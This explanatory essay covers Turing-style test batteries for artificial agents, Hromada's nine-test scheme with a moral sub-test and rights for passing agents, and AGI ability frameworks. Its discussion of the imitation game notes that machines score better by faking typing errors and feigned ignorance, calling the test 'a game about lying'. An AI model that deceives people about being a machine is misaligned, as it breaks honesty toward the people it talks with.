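# Testing artificial agents in stages, and where a moral test belongs

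## From one test to a battery of tests

The Turing test assesses whether a machine can converse so well that people mistake it for a human. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950, and it is still the best-known test of machine intelligence. Its only result is a pass or a fail. Some researchers want to replace it with a battery, a set of smaller tests for different kinds of competence. The machine takes these tests in some order, and a rule combines the results into a decision. Daniel Hromada set out the fullest early example in Müller and Ayesh's *Revisiting Turing and his Test* (2012), the proceedings of a symposium in Birmingham. His scheme has nine tests, including one of moral intelligence.

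### The imitation game

Turing called his test the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with two unseen witnesses, a person and a machine, and must decide which is the person. The machine tries to pass for human, while the person, according to *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, tries to help the interrogator. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Turing began with a man and a woman as the witnesses, then put a machine in the man's place.

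Turing wanted an observable substitute for the question "Can machines think?" because nobody could say exactly what thinking is. His reasoning, roughly as Jones and Bergen (2026) give it in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, was that if people cannot tell the machine from the human, they have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent.

*Who are you?* (2026) treats Turing's figures, five minutes of questioning and interrogators who are right no more than 70% of the time, as part of a separate prediction about the machines of around the year 2000, not as the criterion for passing. On what Müller and Ayesh call the standard interpretation, the machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably pick out the human after five minutes. Hernández-Orallo, in *AI Evaluation* (2016), thinks that even this misreads Turing, who in his view introduced the game as a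 philosophical device for answering objections to machine intelligence and never meant it as a working test. If he is right, the complaints below apply more to how others used the game than to Turing.

### Machines that pass

For decades no program passed. The best controlled evidence that some now do comes from Jones and Bergen, who recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a human and a machine at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one who seemed human. This gave 1,023 games. The machines were three large language models (programs that learn to produce text from vast amounts of writing) and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules. In some games the language model also had instructions to play a young, introverted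 person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

The table shows how often interrogators took the machine for the human. At 50% they are doing no better than a coin toss.

| Machine | Persona | 5-minute games | 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 | yes | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% | – |
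| ELIZA | no | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% | – |

The experiment included ELIZA, a machine that attentive interrogators should catch, because a machine would also reach 50% if interrogators were bored and guessing. They mostly caught ELIZA, but they picked GPT-4.5 over the real person nearly three times out of four, which is more than a pass requires. A repeat with 205 new participants and 396 games of 15 minutes each addressed the concern that five minutes is too short, although GPT-5's lead over chance there was marginal.

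The models did much worse without the persona instructions, even though they still knew they were in a Turing test and had the same background information. Bergen commented in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that takes.

A newer study supports the same conclusion with weaker evidence. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran the three-player game in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2, which wrote its own role instructions. They expected it to fail because such models learn from text that contains little Finnish. In 36 games of 30 to 100 minutes, 17 final judgements were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, so the model passed by their criterion. But with so few games, the results would also be consistent with judges who are right two-thirds of the time, and the study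 did not include ELIZA to check that the judges could detect a poor imitation. Segersven and Henttonen also mention that other versions of the test have produced different results.

### Three complaints

One complaint is that the test gives an overall result but doesn't show which abilities a machine has. At the bottom of the table, ELIZA, which matches keywords to stock replies, scored within two points of GPT-4o, which can write working programs, so the scores alone would make the two look similar.

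A pass also doesn't show why the interrogator failed to spot the machine. The machine's text may be so like human text that no reader could do better than chance, or it may differ in ways the reader misses. To separate these possibilities, Zhao and colleagues collected answers by people and by GPT models to short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding. They showed the answers in pairs, one human and one machine, and asked over 3,800 people to pick one out. A simple statistical model using features such as punctuation, typing errors and length could separate the human answers from GPT-5's with about 92% accuracy. People who had to find the human answer scored 0.27 on a scale of sensitivity where zero is chance, while GPT-5 scored about 2 on the same task. People therefore missed most of a difference that was present in the text. They still did slightly better than chance, so this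 was not strictly a pass, and single answers are easier to study than live conversation.

Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Inverse Turing Bench*, using 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's games. The human interrogators had been right in about 55% of them. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, was right in 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine text, in 89%. So the same conversations can count as a near-pass or a clear failure, depending on the judge. The best automatic judges are newer than the machines they judged and may have seen such output in training, which would inflate their scores. A battery does not remove this dependence on the judge if people still judge each part, but it can show where an agent is strong and where it is weak.

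Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, objected that the full test offered researchers little guidance because no program came close to passing it. Programs now pass it, so it still offers little guidance.

Another complaint is that the test covers only typed conversation. Typed questions can reach almost any field of human activity, as Turing would reply, but talking about an activity is different from carrying it out. Questions about human experience were among the least effective in Jones and Bergen's games, probably because the models have read a great deal about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Such questions did work in an earlier game among rock climbers, cited by Segersven and Henttonen, in which the model had the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear. Either way, the interrogator is testing descriptions, whereas Müller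 and Ayesh want to test whether a system can act successfully in surroundings that its designers could not fully predict.

Several researchers have responded by broadening the imitation game. The "Total Turing Test", which Legg and Hutter list among the more demanding versions, adds perception and bodily action. The "embodied Turing test", as *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence* describes it, requires machines to handle the physical world as skilfully as their living counterparts. *Human or Machine?* (2026) applies the test to spoken conversation. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) used 1,916 human judges and six tasks, three in language and three in vision, ranging from word association to object detection. The company Tavus claims that 48% of the people who talked live with its video agent took it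 for a person. The Bulgarian news report *Половината хора решиха, че говорят с човек* repeats this figure, but the company is its only source. Machines can therefore imitate people in more than text. But each added channel is in effect another test, and anyone who runs several has to decide how the results fit together.

The last complaint, which Legg and Hutter call the more common objection, is that the test measures humanness and so rewards imitation. A machine does better by faking typing errors and pretending to be slow at arithmetic. Legg and Hutter also recall a judge who mistook a human witness for a machine because the judge thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

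Recent results support them. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of Jones and Bergen's games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Ignorance was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human being, which explains how a machine can beat real people at it. In the university's account, Jones called the test "a game about lying" for the models. That is a nuisance when testing spatial skill or arithmetic, but it is worse when testing moral competence, because a machine that honestly says it is a machine loses.

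Splitting the Turing test into several tests does not necessarily stop it from rewarding imitation. Hromada's nine tests are each a Turing test for one kind of intelligence, so imitation helps a machine pass all of them. The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle had already objected that a machine could pass a Turing test without any real intelligence, for instance by looking up its replies in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter observe that this objection applies to any test based only on outward behaviour, and most batteries are tests of this kind.

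### The terms

Discussions of batteries use several words that are easy to run together.

- An artificial agent is a program or robot that perceives its surroundings and acts on them to reach goals. A program that reads a traveller's messages and books the flights is one.
- Autonomy is how far an agent acts without human direction. The booking program has more of it if it pays for the ticket without asking. (Hromada also uses the word in Immanuel Kant's sense, for an agent that gives itself its own law.)
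- A sub-test is one test in a battery, aimed at one kind of competence, such as recognising an angry face.
- A layered battery is a set of sub-tests arranged in stages or levels, with a rule for moving from one to the next. The examination for a driving licence is an everyday case in countries where candidates must pass a theory paper before they may take the road test.
- A single-score test reports one number or one yes-or-no verdict for the whole agent. The Turing test is one, and so is an IQ score.
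- Moral competence is the ability to judge and act well for morally relevant reasons, which is more than producing acceptable answers. A nurse who tells a patient the truth because the patient has a right to it shows moral competence; a program that prints the same sentence because such sentences usually come next does not.
- Moral standing is being owed moral consideration. A newborn baby has it, and has no moral competence yet.

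### What every battery must have

In the driving licence example, somebody had to decide on a division, an order and a pass rule. The division splits driving into knowing the rules and handling the car, and leaves out engine repair. The order puts the theory paper first, presumably because a candidate who does not know what a red light means is a danger on the road. The pass rule requires candidates to pass both parts, so a perfect theory paper cannot make up for bad driving. Changing any of these decisions would change who gets a licence.

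A battery for artificial agents needs the same three decisions, and they are harder to make. There is no agreed list of what an agent must be able to do, and no obvious reason to test linguistic competence before spatial competence, for example. The pass rule matters most when the sub-tests measure very different things, because an agent can fail one of them badly and still pass if the rule averages the scores.

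Whether one of the sub-tests should be moral depends on all three decisions. The argument for including one is that the other sub-tests measure what an agent can do, and an agent that can do more can also do more harm. However, a moral sub-test may pass agents that give acceptable answers without distinguishing them from agents that act well, which is the same complaint made about imitation. A designer who includes one must also decide whether to give it before or after the agent has shown that it can do much, and whether a good score elsewhere can make up for failing it.

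## A complete example: Hromada's nine tests

Hromada's scheme covers, at least in outline, everything a battery of tests needs: a division of competence, a hierarchy, a pass rule and a proposal for what should happen to an agent that passes. In his five-page paper, *From Age&Gender-based Taxonomy of Turing Test Scenarios towards Attribution of Legal Status*, he seeks a standard way to settle the legal status of artificial agents, by which he means robots, chatbots and any other non-organic system that can hold a verbal exchange. He proposes to run many different Turing tests, give each one a short code, and grant civil rights to machines that pass them all.

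### Reading the label

Hromada is more interested in the judge and the human counterpart (the person whom the judge has to tell apart from the machine) than in the machine, which is the subject of most discussion of the Turing test. He thinks that both people's age, gender and expertise affect the result, so he includes age and gender in the test's name.

His example is F21TT18M. F21 means that the judges were women aged 21, TT stands for Turing test, and 18M means that the human counterparts were men aged 18. A machine earns the label if a statistically relevant number of such judges fail to recognise it as artificial when they compare it with such men. The ages can be group averages. The gender letters are optional, so 21TT18 is also valid, and TT alone means only that the machine has passed at least one Turing test that the research community accepts. The label does not include expertise,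 although Hromada mentions it alongside age and gender.

Once age and gender are part of the game, a machine can aim at something other than passing for human, such as convincing the judge that it is older than its human rival, or that it is the woman and the rival is not. Hromada notes that the gender version is very close to Turing's original game. *A Cracked Mirror* (2026) uses a related task with no human rival. Participants chat for three minutes with each of five AI agents and then rate how masculine or feminine each one sounded.

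A longer form of the label has two letters between the Ts that show which kind of intelligence the judges tested. M42TmoT18F describes a machine that men aged 42 took for a woman of at least 18 in a test of moral intelligence ("mo").

### The baby and the mother

Hromada works out only one sub-test in any detail, F23TemT1, which tests emotional intelligence ("em") with a 23-year-old woman as the judge and a one-year-old as the human counterpart.

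Hromada divides emotional intelligence into three abilities: expressing one's internal states in a way that affects somebody else, interpreting the other's expressions, and adapting one's own expressions to that interpretation. Typed messages are a poor way to test any of them. He argues that the rhythm, tempo and tremble of a voice usually affect a listener sooner than the words do. He also wants the test to cover facial expressions. An animated face on a screen would be enough for the first versions, but later ones would need a robotic face.

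In the test, the judge interacts with two "babies" through webcams, microphones, speakers and touch screens, and tries to work out which is human. The human baby reaches for the part of the tablet where the judge's smiling face appears. The artificial baby is software that combines a smile detector, a wire-frame model of a face and a program that synthesises a pleasing cry. Hromada thought that the technology of 2012 was in theory good enough for this, and that the judge might well find the artificial baby more human than the real one. He concedes that the set-up leaves out touch, taste and smell, which matter a great deal between a mother and a baby.

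Hromada uses the example to show that the result depends on the people involved. A baby whose autism made it hard to interpret smiles would probably seem less natural than either another baby or software with a well-tuned smile detector. Hromada also expects a young mother to judge differently from a man of the same age who has never seen such a small baby. This is his main argument for recording gender.

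The argument is weak because the mother and the man differ in experience as well as gender, and experience seems the more likely explanation. A male nurse on a maternity ward would presumably do better than a woman who had never held a baby. The example instead supports recording a person's expertise, which Hromada leaves out.

Later experiments with typed and spoken conversation also found little evidence that the judge's gender matters. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had each judge talk to one human or machine for five minutes. Older judges were less accurate, but gender, education and frequency of chatbot use had no significant effect. *Human or Machine?*, which studied spoken conversation, found similar results for age and gender, but familiarity with AI did matter. The most experienced judges were right 78.8% of the time and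 the least experienced 64.2%.

Even the effect of age is uncertain. Hager and colleagues report that in Jones and Bergen's later three-player games, accuracy was not consistently related to age, chatbot use or what people said they knew about language models. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were better at picking out the machine's answer in some of their tests, but no better at picking out the human one. A label should record whatever changes the result most, and judges' gender does not look like a strong candidate, although these findings don't rule out a gender effect in a test with babies.

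The format of the game seems more useful to record in a test's label than the judges' age and gender. In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) gave two groups of judges the same small language model, with the same instructions to act human. One group chatted with it for two minutes, had no human to compare it with, and was right 44% of the time. The other group had five minutes, a human witness in a second window and a bonus for the right answer, and was right 71% of the time. The judges' age and gender made no significant difference in either group, though with only 41 judges in one and 31 in the other, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Two laboratories could therefore award the same label, F21TT18M, after games of very different difficulty.

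The counterpart's age is easier to defend. A program that smiles and cries like a one-year-old has shown far less than one that can comfort a grieving adult, yet both could be said to have passed a Turing test of emotional intelligence. The final 1 in F23TemT1 separates the two cases by giving the counterpart's age.

### Nine types in three clusters

Hromada takes his division of competence from the psychologist Howard Gardner, who held that human intelligence consists of several separate abilities. He thinks the idea suits machines because their abilities are so uneven. His example is the chess computer Deep Blue, which had no emotional abilities. He proposes nine types of competence, though he expects research to add more, and groups the nine as follows.

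| Cluster | Types | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Babbling (BA) | moral (mo), linguistic (li), emotional (em) | develop in early childhood and concern other beings |
| Sensual (SE) | musical (mu), visual (vi), mathematico-logical (ml) | develop relatively late and are where genius tends to appear |
| Carnal (CO) | organic (or), spatial (sp), sexual (sx) | need a material body and are more inborn than learned |

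Organic intelligence is the ability to stay alive, for instance by finding digestible food or escaping a predator. Hromada suggests testing it by sending the agent into a forest to survive for a day. Spatial intelligence covers movement and the sense of one's own body, and dancing might test it.

Hromada puts moral intelligence in the same cluster as babbling because all three types in that cluster begin when a child notices that there are other beings in the world. The child then has to communicate with them, avoid hurting them and try to understand them. Hromada also suspects that children learn morals much as they learn grammar, by inferring general rules from good examples. Hromada and Gaudiello returned to this idea in *Introduction to Moral Induction Model and its Deployment in Artificial Agents* (2014).

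The grouping is loose, as Hromada acknowledges. He says that some of his reasons are aesthetic and that nobody has forbidden dividing the world into triads, and he leaves room for sounder clusterings. His own account of emotional intelligence would support a different one. He writes that it depends most on sight and then on hearing, often overlaps with visual intelligence, and belongs somewhere between the musical and linguistic kinds, so it could just as well go into the sensual cluster. He puts visual intelligence in the cluster that develops late, although the one-year-old in his own test has to recognise a smile. He mentions genius, so he may be thinking of a painter's talent, but then the test for visual intelligence would have little to do with babies' eyesight.

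### The meta-modular level

Hromada puts a single top level above the clusters and calls it "meta-modular". To reach it, an agent must pass every test for a given age group and every combination of those tests. This is a conjunctive rule in the terms used here, so an excellent result in mathematics can't make up for a failed moral test.

Hromada doesn't count the tests. Each of the nine types is either in a combination or out of it, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possibilities. Leaving out the empty combination, there are 511 tests, nine for single types and 502 for combinations of two or more. This count assumes one agreed test for each type, but Hromada expects many. The three clusters are three of the 84 possible groups of three types. An agent must pass all 84 anyway, so the clusters don't affect the verdict, and moving moral intelligence into another cluster would leave the same agents at the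 top.

Hromada doesn't explain what a combined test would look like. It must involve more than passing two tests separately, or the demand for combinations would add nothing. In a combined test of moral and emotional intelligence, the agent might have to give somebody bad news while watching the person's face. An agent that could reason about honesty and also recognise distress might still fail to do both at once. So the idea has some merit, but it is much harder to think of a test that combines musical, organic and mathematico-logical intelligence and nothing else.

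Certifying one agent for one age group would also take about 51,000 sessions if each of the 511 tests used 100 judges, and every judge would have to be the right age. Jones and Bergen used about 100 interrogators for each kind of witness in their 2024 experiment, and their estimate of how often people took GPT-4 for a human still ranged from 44% to 63%.

The same experiment shows a gap in the pass rule. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of its games and real people to be human in 67% of theirs. GPT-4 passed if the standard is 50%, but it did significantly worse than the humans. Hromada wants the machine compared with human counterparts but sets no threshold, so it is unclear which result would count. He later loosens the condition further and imagines an agent that reaches the top level by convincing 18-year-old women that it is older, more feminine or more human than its rival.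 An agent could presumably seem older than its rival without having all the abilities the battery is meant to test.

The meta-modular label is also provisional. When the scientific community accepts a new test, an agent that fails it loses the label until it can pass. If researchers agreed on a tenth type of intelligence, the number of combinations would rise from 511 to 1,023. This is reasonable for a technical certificate, which should reflect the best tests available. It is awkward when civil rights depend on the certificate, because an agent could lose those rights by failing a newly accepted test.

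### The autonomous agent and its rights

Hromada reserves the title "artificial autonomous agent", or AAA, for an agent that reaches the meta-modular level with judges and human counterparts of the same age, and possibly the same gender. An agent that passes with judges and counterparts aged 21 has the label 21TMMT21, or AAA21 for short. In his view, people should decide whether to accept the machine into their own age group as "equal among equals".

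An F21TT18M agent could not have this title, because its judges are three years older than its counterparts. But near the start of the paper, Hromada proposes giving such an agent certain legal rights, especially if it passed a meta-modular test. He doesn't explain how that proposal fits with the later condition.

The word "autonomous" raises a bigger problem. Hromada uses it in Kant's sense, of giving oneself one's own law, but he infers directly that an agent that integrates all the intelligences is "hence autonomous". A machine could pass every test in the battery by following rules that its makers had written in full detail. The moral test comes closest to Kant's idea because the agent must give reasons for what it would do, but those reasons could still be somebody else's.

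Getting from a title to civil rights takes three steps. Researchers define the tests, a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) turns them into a standard, and somebody persuades the public that giving certified agents some civil rights is in the public's own interest. Hromada thinks the law would then need only one sentence, saying that AAAs have the same rights and responsibilities as their human counterparts. In a liberal society, an AAA21, but not an AAA17, could then join an adults-only discussion forum. An AAA15 might have a bank account and make payments according to its built-in values.

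It is hard to tell how firmly he means this. In the abstract he says that an AAA should have all the rights and responsibilities that go with its age. In the body of the paper he makes a more modest claim, which is much easier to accept. He says there that he doesn't feel able to answer whether an AAA21 should have the rights of a human adult, and that the value of his notation is that it makes such questions easier to ask.

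His legal argument is that Roman-derived legal systems already give rights to non-organic entities such as corporations. For a similar claim in the summary, he cites a novel by Isaac Asimov. The corporate precedent is real, but it doesn't support his tests much, because no corporation became a legal person by resembling a human being. Lawmakers could treat artificial agents like corporations without using a Turing test. They may not even need to make the agents legal persons. Chopra and White, in *Artificial Agents*, concluded that the law can account for contracts made by artificial agents without doing so. By the same reasoning, a program could probably make payments from an account that belongs to somebody else.

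Attaching rights to ages also raises problems. As Mondaq's *Artificially Intelligent Entities as Legal Persons* points out, a minor has legal rights but needs a guardian to make legally valid decisions. An AAA15 with exactly the rights of a 15-year-old would need a guardian too, and Hromada doesn't suggest one. Its manufacturer would be an obvious candidate, but would have its own interests. Unlike a human, an AAA15 would stay 15 until it passed the tests for a higher age, and it might lose its AAA15 status if researchers accepted a new test that it failed.

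Hromada adds that nobody may use the scheme to take rights away from an organic agent, and says that any attempt to do so would void the proposal. He needs this condition because a blind person might fail the visual test, and in his own example an autistic baby does worse than software. These people have rights regardless, so passing the tests can't be what gives humans their rights. Hromada proposes that passing is enough to give a machine rights, but he never explains why resembling people in nine kinds of ability should be enough when people don't need those abilities to have rights.

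### A hierarchy with almost no sequence

Hromada calls his scheme a hierarchy because the clusters contain the types and the meta-modular level contains everything, but it doesn't set an order for giving the tests. The paper doesn't require an agent to pass the linguistic test before the moral one, or to finish one cluster before starting another. Hromada does write of raising an agent "brick after brick" towards autonomy, but he is describing how engineers might solve one problem at a time, and they could start anywhere. His remarks about which abilities develop early in childhood could have supplied an order, but he uses them only to sort the types into clusters. The moral test therefore has no set place in the sequence, although failing it is enough to veto an agent.

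The age levels are the only part of the scheme that comes in sequence. A test for one-year-olds can lead to a test for two-year-olds, which Hromada describes as the first test plus a "little bit of Freud" and a lot of Piaget, the psychologist who studied how children's thinking develops. Rights for an AAA15 could come before rights for an AAA21. Yet he doesn't say that an agent must pass at 15 before it may try at 21, or which tests belong to which age. Sexual intelligence has no place in tests with children, so the full set of 511 could apply only to adults. Agents would have to qualify as AAA15 or AAA17 on a shorter list, which he doesn't provide.

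An age level is at least workable for a moral test. *Designing and Applying a Moral Turing Test* describes an experiment with Korean schoolchildren aged about ten, and proposes that a future healthcare robot would pass if it reacted to a similar degree as the children. In Hromada's notation, this test might be called TmoT10. The age would be useful to a hospital, which might want a robot with more mature moral judgement than a ten-year-old's.

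Hromada says that the exact tests still have to be formulated for every type except the moral one, where he relies on earlier proposals to ask a system how it would behave in an ethical dilemma, and why. He describes even his baby test as schematic and incomplete. He expects the spatial, emotional and sexual tests to need a robot, or at least an avatar, and a body creates difficulties of its own. In *AI or Human?* (2025), 34 participants interacted with a robot and had to decide whether a person or an AI was operating it. The experimenters had added a delay to imitate human response times, but participants still gave slowness as a reason 53 times for the AI and 37 times for the human operator. Response speed could also distract judges of a robot's emotional or spatial skill. Hromada reports no trial of his scheme, so his expectations about the mother, the young man and the two babies remain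 guesses.

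## How competence is divided into sub-tests

Hromada based his nine types on Gardner's theory of intelligence. Other designers have started from a different theory, a list of events like those at an athletics meeting, the difficulties in individual questions, or the purpose of the evaluation. The choice matters because a battery can't reveal a weakness in an ability it doesn't test, and most of these batteries include no moral test.

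### By a theory of human abilities

Gardner first set out his theory in 1983 with seven intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, musical, spatial, bodily-kinaesthetic (skilled movement), interpersonal (understanding other people) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). Part of his evidence came from people with uneven abilities, such as a composer who may lose his speech but keep his musical ability after a brain injury, or prodigies who are brilliant at one thing and ordinary at everything else. None of the seven is moral, so Hromada added a moral type.

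Psychometricians, who measure mental abilities with standardised tests, have long objected to Gardner's theory. He didn't derive his list of intelligences from test scores or supply a standard test for each one, so nobody can easily check whether there are seven, five or nine. People who do well at language problems also tend to do well at logical and spatial ones, which suggests these intelligences are less separate than he thought.

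The overlap between abilities is less of a problem in a battery for machines. People's abilities may be correlated because people have similar brains and schooling, whereas a machine's abilities can be as uneven as Deep Blue's. The lack of tests is a bigger problem, since a designer who adopts Gardner's list has to invent every sub-test, as Hromada did with his two babies.

The main alternative is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) report in *A Definition of AGI* that almost all the major intelligence tests clinicians give to individuals now follow it, openly or not. The model is based on factor analysis, in which researchers give many tests to many people and calculate how strongly the scores on each pair of tests correlate. Tests that correlate strongly, such as solving mazes and rotating shapes in the mind, probably draw on a common ability. These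 broader abilities also correlate to some extent, which gives a further level above them. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes three layers, with over 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, 16 broad ones in the middle and general intelligence at the top.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the model to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. One of them, Kevin McGrew, drew up the list of 16 broad abilities. The group leaves out physical abilities, such as touch and movement, and uses ten domains, each weighted at 10%. The table gives a sample task for each domain and the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

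| Domain | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Supply the missing letter in a word | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Count Janet's pens after she buys several packs | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
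| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address that the user gave earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

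Each domain has narrower parts. On-the-spot reasoning consists of induction (4%), deduction (2%), theory of mind, which is working out what other people know or want (2%), planning (1%), and adapting to an unstated rule (1%). In the sample question on theory of mind, Mary takes a can of Pringles containing mouldy crisps to the till, and the AI has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould. No part of the battery tests morality. Theory of mind is the only part wholly devoted to understanding other people, although recognising facial expressions counts towards vision and a kind of empathy counts towards common sense.

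The sub-tests describe tasks and give examples, but they have no fixed set of questions. Anyone can apply them by hand and change the questions as better ones appear, which makes it harder for a company to train its model on the answers. However, two evaluators could give the same model different scores.

The theory helped find a weakness that few people would think to look for. An ordinary school examination doesn't need to test whether someone can store new memories, because every healthy adult can. Hendrycks and colleagues did test for this, and GPT-5 scored zero, though it had full marks in mathematics. They explain that users may not notice because developers compensate by letting a model reread a long record of earlier work each time, which is expensive and stops working when the record covers weeks.

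CHC theory doesn't determine how much each ability should count. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) distinguishes the theory, which psychologists developed before the dispute about AGI began, from later decisions about how to adapt the tests and weight the results. Because the ten domains are fixed in advance, an evaluator can't quietly drop the ones in which a favoured system does badly. But Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. Some of their own look odd. For example, the ten parts of speed share 10% of the score, so moving a mouse pointer quickly counts about as much as planning.

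*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same model but uses only five domains and gives sensory and motor ability half of the total score. An AI with full marks in quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning but none in sensing and movement would score 0.5 out of 1. Hendrycks and colleagues would not deduct any points for its inability to move.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, draws more widely on psychology and neuroscience. Its framework has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. These ten faculties only partly match the ten domains in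 *A Definition of AGI*, which gives three domains to memory and none to metacognition, so research on human thinking evidently leaves designers a lot of freedom.

Burnell and colleagues propose to test a system in three steps. For each faculty, evaluators first give the system a range of private tasks that an outside body has checked. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they work out what percentage of these people the system beats on each faculty. The tools must be the same because a system that can search the internet may answer a history question without remembering any history. The only profiles so far are made up to illustrate the method, and Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

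Social cognition includes reading faces and voices, theory of mind, cooperation and negotiation. It also includes persuasion and deception, which Burnell and colleagues note could be harmful. A skilled fraudster would do well on tests of social cognition, so these tests can't replace a test of moral competence. The framework leaves a system's values to separate tests of what the system tends to do.

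### By event

Two proposals for testing AI borrow the format of the Olympic decathlon, which consists of four runs, three jumps and three throws. The choice of events doesn't follow a theory of the human body, so the organisers could replace one without contradicting physiology.

Shane Mueller designed the "cognitive decathlon" for Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA), an American research programme on AI systems modelled on the brain. In a 2008 conference paper, *Is the Turing Test Still Relevant?*, he aimed for a version of the embodied Turing test that researchers could use in practice, with tasks that the best algorithms might manage within five years. The restriction was sensible, because a test that every machine fails can't show which machine is better.

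Mueller (2010) reported on his blog that the programme ended before anyone could use the test. He then released many of the tasks in PEBL, a software package for psychology experiments. According to *A Partial Implementation of the BICA Cognitive Decathlon*, both people and artificial agents can take them, and they focus on skills at which people perform differently from typical AI. Such tasks suit a Turing test, but a battery for certifying agents would also need to cover the skills that people and machines share, because an agent's arithmetic errors can also do damage.

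Simpson and Twardy checked the decathlon against the CHC model, found gaps, and suggested existing psychological tests to fill them. The main risk in dividing by event is that the events can all be good tests and still miss an important ability. The designer may not notice the omission without an independent list of abilities to check against.

The other proposal, *I-athlon* (Adams, Banavar and Campbell, 2016), is a method for designing a decathlon-style test. It responds to familiar complaints about the Turing test with a series of events that reward rational behaviour, cover several dimensions of intelligence and show gradual progress. As far as possible, the events should also run automatically and have objective scores.

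Rewarding rational behaviour would remove the incentive to fake typing errors. Automatic scoring, however, would probably exclude moral events, because designers who follow this method will tend to choose abilities that are easy to score. A computer can time an agent's run through a maze, but a person has to judge whether the agent was right to break a promise, and reasonable people may disagree.

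When an agent fails an event, testers also can't tell why from the result alone. Suppose a robot has to fetch a red cup from the next room and comes back with nothing. It may have misunderstood the request, failed to find the room, failed to recognise the cup or failed to grip it. If another event also involves finding a room, the robot can lose points twice for the same weakness, just as a slow decathlete loses points in the sprint, the hurdles and the long jump.

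### By what a task demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate each test question on 18 scales according to how much it demands of whoever answers it. Eleven scales cover abilities such as attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and spatial reasoning. Five cover knowledge, for example of natural science or everyday life. Of the other two, one measures how unusual the question is, because a familiar question may be easy for a model that has seen the answer. The other measures how much work the question involves, because ten simple sums are harder to get entirely right than one.

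Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. In a well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the solver must say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions in this way, drawn from 63 tasks in 20 existing AI benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). On a sample, the model's ratings agreed well with levels that five people had settled on together, with an average correlation of 0.86.

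They then measured the abilities of 15 language models on the same scales. To measure a model's ability in natural science, for instance, they took the questions in which no other demand was higher than the demand for scientific knowledge, and found the level of that demand at which the model would get half of the questions right. For Llama-3.1-405B, that level was 4.3. Adding more hard questions would lower the model's average score but should leave this figure roughly unchanged.

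An evaluator can compare a model's abilities with the demands of a question the model has never seen. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands on those scales are 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail, because the question requires 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. For their actual forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical predictor for each model on the ratings and a measure of how easy each question was to guess.

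They judged the predictors partly by a figure with a simple meaning. Pick at random one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong. The figure is the chance that the predictor gave the first question the higher probability of success, so guessing would yield 50%. The predictors reached 84% on the kinds of question they had trained on, 81% on new tasks and 75% on new benchmarks. (These are averages over the 15 models in which the more accurate models count for more.)

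The scales predict well, but a language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks and reached 79% on new ones. The scales had a clearer advantage in the accuracy of their probabilities, which on new tasks were off by about 2 percentage points on average, against 7.5 for the language model. The scales also provide a reason for each prediction. A hospital choosing an AI to summarise medical notes would learn more from "weak at identifying relevant information" than from a 60% chance of success alone.

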